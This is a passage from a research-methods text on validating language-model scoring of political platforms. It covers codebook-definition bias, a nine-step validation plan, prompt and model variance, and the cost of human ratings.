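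Because of the last requirement, no correction can repair a badly defined concept. Halterman and Keith demonstrated this with simulated data in *What is a protest anyway?* Peaceful protests had a small positive effect on an outcome, and violent ones had a strong negative effect. The researcher wanted to estimate the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook didn't mention violence, so the human coders counted both kinds. Design-based supervised learning gave a biased estimate however accurate the model was, because it relied on those human labels for its correction. With a codebook that excluded violence, the estimate was right on average. Halterman and Keith chose the effects themselves, so the simulation shows that this bias can occur but not how common it is in real studies.

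The same would happen with platforms if the raters had no instructions on tariffs. The corrected mean would shift towards whatever the raters took "left" and "right" to mean, and the standard error would not reflect the problem.

### A validation plan for a generate-and-score study

The plan below is for a study that generates platforms at requested scores and then has a model score them. It starts with the definition, because most later checks depend on it, and leaves most of the human ratings until the procedure is final. Halterman and Keith recommend a similar order, with tests that need no human labels before those that do. Its numbers are meant for a study that needs to detect differences of about 1 point on a scale from -10 to +10.

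| Step | What to run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define | Write down what left and right mean, including the disputed cases. Two people who know American politics each score 20 platforms using only this text. | They put a platform on opposite sides of zero and the definition doesn't settle who is right. |
| 2. Check the replies | Compare 50 replies by hand with the numbers that the software extracted. | Any misread number, or refusals concentrated on particular issues. |
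| 3. Test the instructions | Reverse the scale so that positive means left. Separately, add a rule that platforms mentioning elephants get no score, and add such a mention to half of the texts. | The signs don't flip, or the model ignores the rule. |
| 4. Measure stability | Score 30 platforms with three prompt wordings and three models, twice each (540 scores). | The versions' average scores differ by more than 1 point. |
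| 5. Run the round trip | Generate and score ten platforms for each of the 18 issues. | The slope within either party is close to zero. |
| 6. Check a known pattern | Compare the slope for an issue on which the parties agree, such as human trafficking, with the slope for climate. | The slopes are about the same. |
| 7. Edit the texts | Add party names, change the tone and reverse policies, one edit at a time. | A party name moves the average score by more than half a point, or by more than reversing a policy does. |
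| 8. Collect human ratings | Fix the procedure and generate the full collection. Have 16 people rate each of 100 platforms drawn from it at random, without seeing any scores. | The within-party correlation between the model and the ratings is far below the limit set by the ratings' reliability. |
| 9. Correct and report | Use the ratings to correct the averages and regressions. | The main result disappears. |

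A large gap between requested scores and human ratings in step 8 means the platforms do not match the positions requested. The researcher can still use them by analysing the human ratings and corrected scores instead of the requested scores.

Step 4 also shows how to spend the rest of the budget. Messing recommends a small pilot of this kind because the main source of variation differs between studies. In his analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt's wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much as the original reduced it by only another 5%. If the versions in step 4 disagree too much, the researcher may still be able to continue by averaging scores over several models, as long as they do the same for the full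 collection.

The 1,600 ratings in step 8 would cost about £144 at the 9p per rating that Le Mens and Gallego paid. A study that will later score real politicians' platforms should also run the earlier test on little-known candidates' issue pages before step 9.

After a failure in steps 2 to 7, the researcher should fix the prompt, the model or the definition and repeat those steps on newly generated platforms, because the old ones were used to choose the fix. A failure in step 8 is harder to correct, because once the researcher changes the scorer in response to the ratings, those ratings can no longer test it. The researcher then needs a new random sample and new raters, or can drop the model's scores and report only the human ratings.
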